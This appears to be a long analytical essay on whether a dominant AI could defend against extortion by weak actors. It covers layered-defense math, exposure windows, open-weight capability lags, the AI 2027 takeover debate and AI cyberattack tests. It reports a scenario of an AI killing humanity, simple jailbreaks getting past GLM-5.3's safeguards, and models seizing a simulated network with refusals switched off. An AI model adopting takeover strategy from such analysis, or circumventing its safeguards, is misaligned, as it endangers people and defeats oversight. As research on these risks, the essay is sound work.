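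Local superiority also allows a little leakage, because it requires only that an attack on a covered point have "approximately zero" success. Small leaks add up across points, as they do over repeated attempts on a single shield. If each of 1,000 covered points leaks only 0.1 percent of the time, an attacker who can make an independent attempt on each has a 63 percent chance of getting through somewhere.

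A defender with many points to watch may also run short of attention. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a defender that divides a fixed capacity to process warning signs among its attack surfaces. If each surface's warnings help protect only that surface, protection per surface shrinks toward zero as the number of surfaces grows, but if every warning helps protect all surfaces, each one benefits from the full capacity.

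Bono uses a ratio to compare how much one more unit of attacking effort and one more unit of defending effort change the chance of a breach. If surfaces don't share warnings, going from 1 surface to 100 makes the ratio 100 times worse for the defender. If a warning on one surface is a tenth as useful on the others, the ratio is only about 9 times worse, and with full sharing it does not change. One actor running all the defenses could presumably share warnings much better than thousands of rival companies can. Even with full sharing, the expected number of breaches in Bono's model grows with the number of surfaces because there are more places to breach.

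Defenders also need less testing when each repair stops many attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Suppose there are 1,000 such attacks, and each round of testing tries one at random. If each repair stops only the attack that revealed the problem, the defender needs about 7,500 rounds on average to stop them all. If the attacks fall into 10 families of 100, and one repair stops a whole family, the defender needs about 29. The size of an attack surface therefore depends on how well the defender understands it, and counting every possible attack separately may greatly exaggerate that size.

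### Layers against many independent attacks

An attack may also need more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-day flaws in Windows. An attacker who needs four flaws and has found exactly four will succeed only if the defender has missed all of them. If the defender finds 90 percent of all flaws, the chance of that is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

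Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, analyzed what happens when a defender stacks many such obstacles and AI greatly increases the number of attacks. Today's mass attacks usually all succeed or all fail against a given target because they repeat one technique. Lohn considered the case where AI agents are creative enough to make every attempt different.

Suppose an attacker must get through n layers, each of which fails with probability p, and attackers make m independent attempts. (Lohn uses other letters.) The chance that at least one attempt gets through everything is

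1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ

which is close to m × pⁿ when that number is small. Adding a layer multiplies the leak rate by p, so a steady increase in layers offsets an exponential increase in attempts. Lohn's example has layers so weak that each fails 43 percent of the time. Ten of them hold the chance of a breach to about 0.1 percent against five attempts. Holding it there against a million attempts takes 25 layers, and against a billion it takes 33. A leak rate of 0.1 percent is also the break-even rate for the larger threat in the last section.

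This is encouraging for a defender who fears being overwhelmed by cheap automated attackers, but Lohn also considered attackers who learn. In the extreme case, every layer stops the first attempt, but the attacker can always beat it afterwards. The attacker would get through fifteen layers in 30 attempts, so the defender would have to catch the attacker before then.

Lohn's version of this problem is more hopeful. The defense has 15 layers, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break. The defender has a 5 percent chance of noticing each attempt and repairs everything when it does. With 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is a little under 5 percent. Doubling the number of layers, the difficulty of each layer or the rate of detection cuts that chance to about one in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers raises it only to about 9 percent.

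These results assume that the layers fail independently. A weakness that opens every layer at once, such as a stolen administrator's password, sets a minimum leak rate that extra layers cannot lower. Lohn also points out that extra layers can slow work, annoy users and cost money.

The formula describes attacks on a single target, but a dominant AI would have many targets to defend. In Lohn's example, defending against a million attempts instead of five takes two and a half times as many layers, but defending a million sites instead of five would take 200,000 times as many if each site needed its own. Digital defenses may escape this problem because copying software costs almost nothing, although identical copies would share the same flaws. Physical defenses such as guards, air filters and interceptors cost much more to copy. The number of sites a dominant AI must protect could therefore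 be a bigger problem for it than the number of attackers.

### Flaws that keep arriving

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, both sides apply all their investment in a single round. They expected that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but had not explored this in depth. Their software model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that real systems change as vendors update their code and organizations hire new people, and that even a repair can introduce a new flaw.

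*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software in which new flaws keep appearing. Each flaw attracts attackers, who attract others, until the defender finds and patches the flaw. Because patches wait in a queue, the effective patching rate is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the group of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which the defender finds flaws and the effective patching rate.

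In one numerical example, attackers multiply at a rate of 0.15, while the defender finds flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patches them at an effective rate of 0.20. Attackers then exploit each flaw 34 times on average. When AI doubles the abilities of both sides, the three rates become 0.55, 0.50 and 1.20. The defender now patches faster than attackers multiply but finds flaws more slowly, and the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite. A few flaws cause this by staying open for a very long time and attracting very many attackers. The result depends on attackers multiplying indefinitely. In a version of the model where interest in a flaw fades, the average stays finite.

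A dominant AI would presumably improve its defenses much more than its enemies improved their attacks. If the defender's abilities double while the attackers' stay the same, the same formula gives about 0.9 exploits per flaw, and a tenfold increase gives about 0.02. The number does not reach zero, because each new flaw is open for at least a short time.

Majumdar and Chavan conclude that a defender who keeps testing will eventually stop every attack on an attack surface of fixed size, provided that every remaining attack has a persistent chance of being discovered, that repairs work, and that later changes do not undo them. On a surface that keeps growing, the defender will eventually stop any particular attack, but at every moment some other attack may still work. A dominant AI that kept inventing things would keep creating new surface, so it might have to choose between growing quickly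 and being safe from extortion. It could also test each new system thoroughly before using it, if it could accept the delay.

An attacker might give up before coverage is complete. Majumdar and Chavan also modeled an attacker who decides how hard to search after seeing how quickly the defender finds flaws and recovers from a break-in. Once the product of those two speeds passes a threshold, searching is no longer worthwhile and the attacker does not try. At 81 percent of the threshold, the attacker still succeeds about 10 percent of the time.

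The threshold rises in proportion to what success is worth to the attacker, so a weak actor hoping for an enormous concession would be harder to deter than a thief. The model also assumes that the attacker gains for as long as the break-in lasts. This fits spying, but someone who destroys a city does all the harm at once, so a quick recovery afterward does not reduce the threat.

### Whether there is a balance to measure

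The result of each of these models depends on the numbers used, so it is unclear whether "the offense-defense balance" refers to anything. An essay on the blog The Course Correct calls the belief in a single balance the most important misconception in the field. In its example, seizing half of a mountainous neighbor costs a country three times what the neighbor must spend to stop it. Seizing all of the neighbor might cost only as much as the defense, because the defenders would have to spread out. Attacking a different, more exposed country might cost half as much as defending it. The ratio therefore depends on the attacker's goal and on which two countries are involved.

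Specialists in cyber conflict have reached similar conclusions. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) called sweeping claims about cyberspace misguided because the balance can be assessed only for particular skills and technologies. Slayton also argued for counting an operation's value to each side as well as its cost. Slayton's cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet undermined the usual view that cyberspace favors the attacker. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense, and judged the field too varied for a single answer about AI's effect.

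Even in a controlled experiment, the results depend on how success is defined. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems and defended their own. When defenders got credit only if they also kept their services running, the difference between their success rate and the attackers' rate of breaking in was not statistically significant.

Garfinkel and Dafoe reply by speaking of "an" offense-defense balance instead of "the" balance, and they define it for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Slayton similarly defines the balance for a pair of opponents. The objection is a good reason to distrust a claim that AI favors offense in general, but it matters much less for the question of extortion, where the two actors and the objective are already fixed. For each weapon, F(A, D) is the chance that the attack succeeds, even if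 nobody can yet estimate it well.

The essay's point that a defense against one threat can make another worse is harder to answer. In its example, a third country has a contagious biological weapon that it has never dared to use because the disease would spread back to its own people. The first country then builds impenetrable walls along both of its borders to keep out invaders. The walls would also keep the disease in, so the third country can now use its weapon at much less risk to itself. A dominant AI that sealed its borders against smuggled weapons could make the same mistake.

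## What superior intelligence gives the defender and what it does not

The spending models treat a dominant AI as a very rich defender. It would also be very intelligent, able to foresee weapons that nobody had built and design defenses against them. But someone must still build and install those defenses, and often persuade people to use them, and intelligence speeds up these steps much less than it speeds up design.

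### Thinking and building

A dominant AI might take only an afternoon to design a good air filter that removes engineered germs. Factories would then have to make millions of them, workers would have to install them in schools, offices and trains, and the owners would have to let the workers in.

A lead in intelligence helps most with work that consists of thinking. The dominant AI could run thousands of copies at once to look for software flaws and dangerous technologies as an attacker would, and so find many threats before attackers do. It could also compare far more countermeasures than human engineers can. Detecting an attacker's preparations is partly the same kind of work, since it means spotting patterns in purchases, messages or network traffic. However, the AI can only analyze records it can access and readings from sensors that somebody has installed.

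Factories, materials and energy limit manufacturing. Better management gets more out of a factory, and robots could build more factories, but each generation of machines takes time to build the next. Tests on living bodies are harder to speed up, because a vaccine trial has to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond and for side effects to appear. Good simulations might replace some trials, but only after someone has checked them against real bodies. People also have to cooperate, and some would refuse an injection designed by an AI that already had power over them. A dominant AI would presumably be very good at persuasion, but people who knew that would have a reason to stop listening to it.

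Even for software, which is easy to copy, finished repairs can reach users late. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, tested this on the web browser Firefox, whose developers publish repairs before sending them out in an update. GLM-5.3, an AI model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, used the published repairs to learn where to look, which helped it build working attacks on six recent versions at a cost of about $1,000 each. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser. The attacks took less than two days to build and Firefox updates weekly, so a repair published just after one update could leave users exposed for about five days, even though the design work was already finished.

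### The exposure window

The *exposure window* is the period in which weak actors can mount an attack and the defense against it is not yet in place. Start counting when the dominant AI gains the ability to carry out the attack itself, which should also let it see the danger. The defense is ready once the AI has designed and deployed it. Weak actors are ready after the *capability lag*, the time between the dominant AI gaining an ability and weak actors gaining it. So

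exposure window = design time + deployment time − capability lag

or zero if that number is negative.

Suppose design takes 1 month, deployment takes 36 months and the lag is 7 months. Weak actors can attack from month 7 and the defense is ready in month 37, which leaves 30 months of exposure. The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers.

| Case | Design (months) | Deployment (months) | Lag (months) | Exposure window (months) |
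|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 36 | 7 | 30 |
| Instant design | 0 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| Lag twice as long | 1 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| Deployment twice as fast | 1 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Deployment six times as fast | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

In this example, even an infinitely fast designer saves only one month. Superior intelligence matters much more when design is the slow step. If human scientists would need 20 years to find an antidote that the dominant AI finds in a month, its intelligence shortens the window by 239 months.

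A defender can shorten deployment by choosing designs that existing factories can make and by building up stocks in advance. General-purpose defenses especially help with this, even when a specialized defense would work better against a particular threat, because the defender can start installing them before it knows which threat will come.

The defender can also lengthen the lag by keeping its methods secret and guarding them against theft. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) suggests controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone who knows how to make a dangerous germ still lacks the means.

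The formula assumes that the defender starts work as soon as it has the dangerous ability. A dominant AI that foresaw a weapon a year before it could build one would have an extra year to prepare. But Pilz and colleagues point out that developers may overlook a dangerous ability in their own model until the model is in wide use. In the starting case, a defender that noticed five months late would be exposed for 35 months.

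A defense is usually built gradually, so the risk can change during the window. At a steady pace, the defender in the starting case has protected a sixth of its sites by the time weak actors catch up. This partial coverage helps little if attackers can choose among the remaining sites, for the same reasons that saturation is important. It helps more if protecting one site also lowers the danger to the rest, as when protecting some people from a disease reduces its spread to others.

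Weak actors therefore have the most leverage before the defense is ready. An extortionist who expects the defense to improve has reason to make the demand early, and the defender has reason to stall or to offer concessions that expire once the defense is ready. Encouraging imitators also does less harm as that point approaches, because they have less time to copy the threat. So a rational defender may be more willing to concede in the last months before then than one that faces the same threat forever.

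A longer window increases the risk from attackers who make no demands. If there is a 1 percent chance of an attack each month, the chance of at least one is about 11 percent over 12 months and 26 percent over 30.

### Present-day lags

Nobody can measure the lag behind a superintelligence, but several groups have measured the lag between today's AI models. The strongest models are closed, meaning that users reach them only through their developers, who can watch for misuse. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, alter it and run it in private. The time an open-weight model takes to match an earlier closed one therefore roughly measures how long a frontier ability takes to get beyond its developer's control.

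The 7 months in the starting case comes from cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, matched the scores of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had put the previous version 4 months behind on separate hacking tasks and 7 months behind in attacks on whole simulated networks, though the institute considered the second comparison weaker evidence. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

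The lag is shorter on general benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, and the lag grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model replaced it.

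These estimates depend a lot on how the gap is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for general ability in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. The estimates also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 the US government's testing center put the Chinese company DeepSeek about eight months behind the American leaders. By July, according to Axios's *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), a rival Chinese model had made that lead look much smaller.

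A lead of a few months is long enough to be useful to defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes one example. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 also had strong cyberattack abilities, and in their tests simple techniques got past its safeguards at least 64 percent of the time. The closed model had sped up the search for flaws, but the software's owners still had to fix them and get the fixes to users.

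This is weak evidence of how far weak actors would trail a superintelligent leader. Today's followers are large companies that use similar methods and chips to the leaders and choose to give their models away. A dominant AI would by definition have no such rivals, and it would presumably try to stop anything dangerous from spreading. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer than the published one. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large gains in hacking ability that closed models had made that April.

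The lag could also be shorter than these figures suggest. Stealing a model reduces the lag to almost nothing, and benchmarks average over many abilities, while an attacker may need only one.

### How much ability an attack requires

A leader's head start in months is a poor guide to how much safety its extra ability provides. Pilz and colleagues explain why with a model of how AI abilities spread. The cost of training an AI to a given standard keeps falling because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. For example, training a program to classify pictures with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

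Falling costs have an *access effect*, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, which lets everyone get better performance for the same money. The biggest spenders keep their lead and discover new abilities first, but those abilities later reach smaller companies and eventually individuals.

Suppose that causing some disaster takes 100 units of ability and that everybody's ability doubles each year. The dominant AI has 100 units today, a small state has 25 and a lone individual has about 6. The state can cause the disaster in two years, when the dominant AI has 400 units, and the individual can in four years, when the dominant AI has 1,600. The dominant AI remains 4 times as capable as the state and about 16 times as capable as the individual, but either of them needs only 100 units to cause the disaster. If the defense takes 37 months in all,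 starting today, there is an exposure window of 13 months in which the state could cause the disaster before the defense is ready, and no such window for the individual.

The surplus might still help. Pilz and colleagues expect advanced models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They also note that in direct competition, such as financial trading, a small advantage can bring most of the rewards. Software security is partly like this, since both sides search for the same flaws and the defender wins by finding them first. Poison is different because a smarter defender doesn't make the victim's body more resistant. In the paper's example, an AI that predicts protein behavior very well may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a somewhat weaker AI.

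A superintelligent defender's advantage shrinks near a *performance ceiling*, where more computing power or better methods hardly improve the results. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best one today is barely more useful than a cheap one. Once the defender reaches the ceiling in some field, weak actors catch up, and defense works only if the field itself favors it. The defender could still run more copies of its model because it has more computers, but more copies may not help if, for example, a disease has no possible cure.

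It is unclear how often this would happen. The leads in the protein example are much smaller than a dominant AI's, and Pilz and colleagues cite research suggesting that most uses of AI are far from their technical ceilings. Ceilings also limit attackers. A good enough filter stops even a germ designed by a genius, because the germ is still a particle. Where such a defense is physically possible, designing it is the easy part, and the length of the exposure window depends mainly on how fast the defender can install it.

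### A model of lag, attack and defense

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, built a model of this kind of race in *The Polarity Problem*, which asks whether the future will contain one superintelligent AI or several. In its simplest version, the leading AI attacks a second AI to keep it from becoming a rival, and the second AI tries to get a defense ready first. The second AI begins its development later, by the length of the lag. The leader wins if

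attack time < lag + defense time

where attack time and defense time are how long it takes to plan and carry out each. The time that the AIs need to become capable in the first place drops out, because the model assumes that it is the same for both.

The result depends heavily on the lag. In the paper's illustration, someone who expects the lag to be months, and attack and defense to take days, might give the leader at least a 92 percent chance of winning. If the average times are instead 15 for the lag, 30 for an attack and 3 for a defense, with modest uncertainty about each, the leader's chance is about 0.3 percent.

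A dominant AI facing extortion is ahead, but it is the one defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider this arrangement, in which the second AI's attack succeeds if

lag + attack time < defense time

The lag now works against the attacker. To get the exposure window, subtract the left side from the right, combining design and deployment into defense time, then subtract the time weak actors need to mount an attack once they have the ability. If that takes 3 months, the 30-month window in the starting case shrinks to 27 months.

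Uncertainty weakens a defense that looks likely to be ready in time. Suppose the defender expects to need 9 months, with a standard deviation of 4, and expects weak actors to need 12 months for the lag and the attack together, with a standard deviation of 3. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, the attackers still have about a 27 percent chance of being ready first.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein thought the weaker AI would seldom attack, because the leader would probably strike before the weaker AI was ready. Weak actors have the same reason to be cautious if the dominant AI can find them. But an attack in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model has to disable the other side permanently, while a weak actor only needs to do enough damage to make its demand worth meeting.

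### The exchange over *AI 2027*

A 2025 debate concerned whether physical defenses could keep up with a superintelligence. That April, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which an AI with goals hostile to humanity kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everybody else's defenses stay roughly where they are.

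Buterin accepted the scenario's pace of technological change for the sake of argument. In the scenario, cancer and aging have cures by 2029, and by 2030 the leading AI is covering the land with factories and solar panels. If the strongest AI can do that, he argued, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings, which would make it much harder for a disease to spread. He admitted that installing them quickly would be unrealistic in today's world. His argument also depended on local authorities keeping control of their own defenses, and on the leading AI being unable to hack those defenses all at once or persuade people to stop trying to defend themselves.

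Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular method of attack if it prepared carefully. But he thought a six-month lead would probably be too much for the rival to overcome, because the stronger AI might think of a method the rival had missed or find a way to sabotage the rival's countermeasures. He would have been more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

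The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a takeover and the rollout of large physical systems would both take years, so a six-month delay seemed tolerable. If the leader needs three years to build its robots and factories, a rival that starts six months later still has time to put up filters.

The leader in this exchange is the attacker, but a dominant AI facing extortion is the defender, so Davidson's point works against it. A six-month lead makes little difference to a defense that takes three years to install. Davidson could also assume that the attacker would be slow, because taking over the world requires an army or something like it. A weak actor who only wants to do damage may need very little equipment, in which case only the defender is delayed by having to build things.

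Buterin's point about speed carries over better. A dominant AI able to cover a continent in factories could use them to make filters and sensors without fear that a stronger rival would sabotage the work. If this cut deployment from 36 months to 6, the window in the starting case would close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who replied in the same discussion, doubted that defenses appear just because someone could build them, and asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. A dominant defender would not have to wait for a market or a committee to act, but it would still need people to accept what it built, and their cooperation might then be the slowest step.

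Kokotajlo's point about unforeseen methods applies only partly to defense. An attacking leader needs to find one method that its victims have missed, while a defending leader has to think of every method that any weak actor might find. Superior intelligence helps with both, but defending is a much larger task. The point about sabotage applies more easily, since a dominant AI could interfere with weapons projects it knew about.

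Buterin also argued that defenses need not be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would fail even partly should deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. A weak actor may have much less to lose than such an AI and may need only partial success, since a disease that would kill one person in ten is still a frightening threat.

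## Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks look like the easiest of a weak actor's possible weapons for a dominant AI to stop. Many cyberattacks exploit mistakes in software, and an AI can read software, correct it and copy the corrected version with almost no effort. The defender has to find each flaw, write a repair, called a *patch*, and install it on every machine that runs the faulty code. It could also replace the code with software it has proved correct.

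### Finding flaws and writing patches

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered AI systems that worked without human help to find and patch flaws the organizers had planted in open-source programs. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. The average task cost about $152, and the average patch took 45 minutes.

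Real code is a harder test, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. Project Glasswing, the early-access program for Claude Mythos Preview, reached about 50 organizations, according to Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above in May.

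This does not prove that the model was much better than earlier ones at finding flaws, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use and the organizations may simply have searched more. The best evidence for this view comes from curl, a code library that programmers have audited more heavily than almost any other and had already scanned with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear, though the model wasted less of people's time on false alarms. The evidence of improvement was stronger for *exploits*, the working attacks that make use of a flaw, where the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

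Either explanation favors a dominant AI, which would have both the money and the skill. The curl result also fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which a defender who searches hard enough leaves an attacker with almost nothing to find. But the result shows only that curl has few flaws left that this kind of tool can find. A different kind of search might find more, and most software has been scrutinized far less than curl.

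AI has also made skilled security work much faster. Digital Today reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how an unfamiliar program functioned, a job AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours. The security company Palo Alto Networks claimed that the latest models had done a year's worth of authorized break-in testing in under three weeks.

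Two of the companies in Project Glasswing noticed that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Companies often leave minor flaws unpatched because they have too few engineers, but a defender facing attackers with such a model could no longer safely do this. A dominant AI could do enough engineering work to patch them, but it would still need to check that each patch did not break something else, which is difficult when other programs depend on the faulty behavior.

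### Getting patches installed

A patch protects a system only once someone installs it. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues showed how much an attacker can do in less than two weeks, using the published patch as a guide.

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that most websites use, released emergency patches for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI models. Within five days, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, from SC Media UK. Nobody had yet reported mass attacks. Even so, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access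 to their own sites, so the flaws disrupted organizations that no one had attacked.

A dominant AI could automate much of the work of installing patches. It could test each patch on a copy of a company's system, install it at a quiet hour and undo it if anything went wrong. Old devices are harder to patch. Geller (2026) reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that the discoveries exposed continuing weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Some of the small computers inside pumps, cameras and medical equipment cannot receive updates. Others accept only updates that carry their maker's digital signature, so if the maker has gone out of business and its signing key is lost, the device would reject even a perfect patch from the AI. Someone would then have to physically replace the device.

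### Software proved correct

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do, called its *specification*. Suppose a clinic keeps 500 patient records in numbered slots, and a program returns the record in whichever slot a user asks for. If the programmer forgot to check the number, a request for slot 501 might return whatever the computer happens to store next, possibly a password. The specification is that, for every whole number i, the program reads slot i only if i is between 1 and 500. The program works as follows:

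If i is at least 1 and at most 500, return record i. Otherwise, return an error.

The proof has two cases. If i is between 1 and 500, the program reads slot i, which the specification allows. If i is any other number, the program returns an error and reads nothing. Every whole number falls into one of the two cases, so the program always meets the specification. Testing could cover only some of the infinitely many possible numbers. For larger programs, people write the proof in a language that lets a computer check each step.

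Although the program was proved to meet its specification, it would still let patient 7 read patient 8's record, because the specification doesn't say who may read which records. A dominant AI could look for such omissions by imagining ways people might misuse the system and asking the clinic whether it objects to them. But the clinic may not know what it wants. For example, it might want records to stay private but also want an emergency doctor to be able to open them without permission, and someone has to decide what counts as an emergency.

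The proof also assumes that the computer carries out the program as written. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of processor flaws that could reveal data a check like the clinic's should have protected. A dominant AI could verify the designs of new processors, but flawed older ones would stay in use until someone replaced them, and a factory might not build a chip exactly to its design.

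Until recently, proofs that software is correct were rare because they took so much labor. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a proof that a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code is correct, which took about 20 person-years. At that rate, proving 10 million lines correct would take about 23,000 person-years. A million copies of an AI, each working at the speed of one expert, would need a little over a week if the work divided perfectly. They would need longer in practice because the parts of a large program depend on one another, but labor would no longer be the obstacle.

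Even perfect software does not stop someone who logs in with a stolen password, because it is designed to admit anyone who enters the correct one. Only 40 percent of the businesses in the UK survey had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Insiders already have access. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists them among the main kinds of attacker because they can do great damage with little technical skill, and well-meaning employees can cause it by accident.

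A dominant AI could require two people to approve any dangerous action, watch for unusual behavior and replace many employees with copies of itself. But a trick that deceived one copy would probably work on the others. People would also still need to use the systems, and a criminal could force them to do anything they are allowed to do.

### What AI attackers have done in tests

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, is the strongest evidence so far for the attacking side. It describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the test stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s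 GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No model had completed AISI's small, weakly defended network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

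The test favored the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended, and nobody was defending the network. The lack of a defender matters most here, because a dominant AI would be watching for attacks. If an attack takes 100 steps and the defender has an independent 3 percent chance of noticing each one, the attacker has less than a 5 percent chance of finishing unnoticed.

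Real networks do not always have good defenders. Testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, broke into two organizations that run critical infrastructure and gained wide control of both. Only one organization's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

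GPT-6 Astra did less well at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In the tests described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it succeeded on 39 percent of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated Elite. Well-made targets can therefore still resist today's best models.

These tests measure what attackers with the best models could do to ordinary defenses. A weak actor would get such a model only after the capability lag, and would face defenses that the dominant AI had already tested with a better one. The results are most worrying for systems the dominant AI has not yet defended, because if ordinary criminals can take over an undefended company network for $168, anyone can afford to threaten one.

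### When a shared foundation fails

Unlike a flaw in one program, a flaw in the mathematics behind encryption endangers everyone who relies on that mathematics, however well they wrote their software. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses, which affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet, posed no immediate threat to the public.

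The companies have kept the details secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) responded by urging operators of national security systems to switch sooner to *post-quantum* cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency also listed older algorithms for operators to look for. Valsorda (2026) inferred from this list, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that a very common type, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already preferred the same alternatives.

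Software updates depend on this cryptography too. A computer accepts an update because a digital signature shows that it comes from the right company. An attacker who could forge signatures could pass off hostile software as an official update, so the defender might be unable to send repairs when they were most needed.

Standards for replacing the weak cryptography already exist, so the remaining work is largely deployment. Target dates vary widely. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier that year moved the federal government's deadline from 2035 to 2030, and that Google's target is 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their switch up to the first half of 2027. In the table, weak actors work out how to exploit the weaknesses by July 2027, and each organization finishes at the end of its target period.

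| Who is switching | Planned finish | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | None |
| Google | 2029 | 30 months |
| US federal agencies | 2030 | 42 months |

The July date is only an illustration. Nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows how hard the weaknesses are to find, and turning them into a practical attack may take much longer.

Deadlines may also slip. Hurst points out that the US government told its agencies to adopt a security upgrade for internet addresses by December 2009, and that some federal sites still lack it almost 17 years later. Hurst advises buyers to ask how a device's cryptography can be changed, because equipment bought today may still be running in 20 years and the change may require replacing the circuit board. Partial upgrades are a particular problem for signatures. Valsorda explains that adding a new signing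 key does not protect a system against forgery until the system stops trusting all the old ones.

A dominant AI could do all this much faster than a government, but no update would protect messages that someone had already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. A weak actor who recorded a government's traffic in 2026 could still threaten to publish it in 2036, even if every system in the world were secure by then.

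The post-quantum replacement may also fail. In the same week, Anthropic published a separate result that weakens the mathematics behind its two main standards. Otto reports that the result offers no practical way to break them, but that Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Valsorda instead thought the standards looked sturdier if this was the best attack the laboratories had found.

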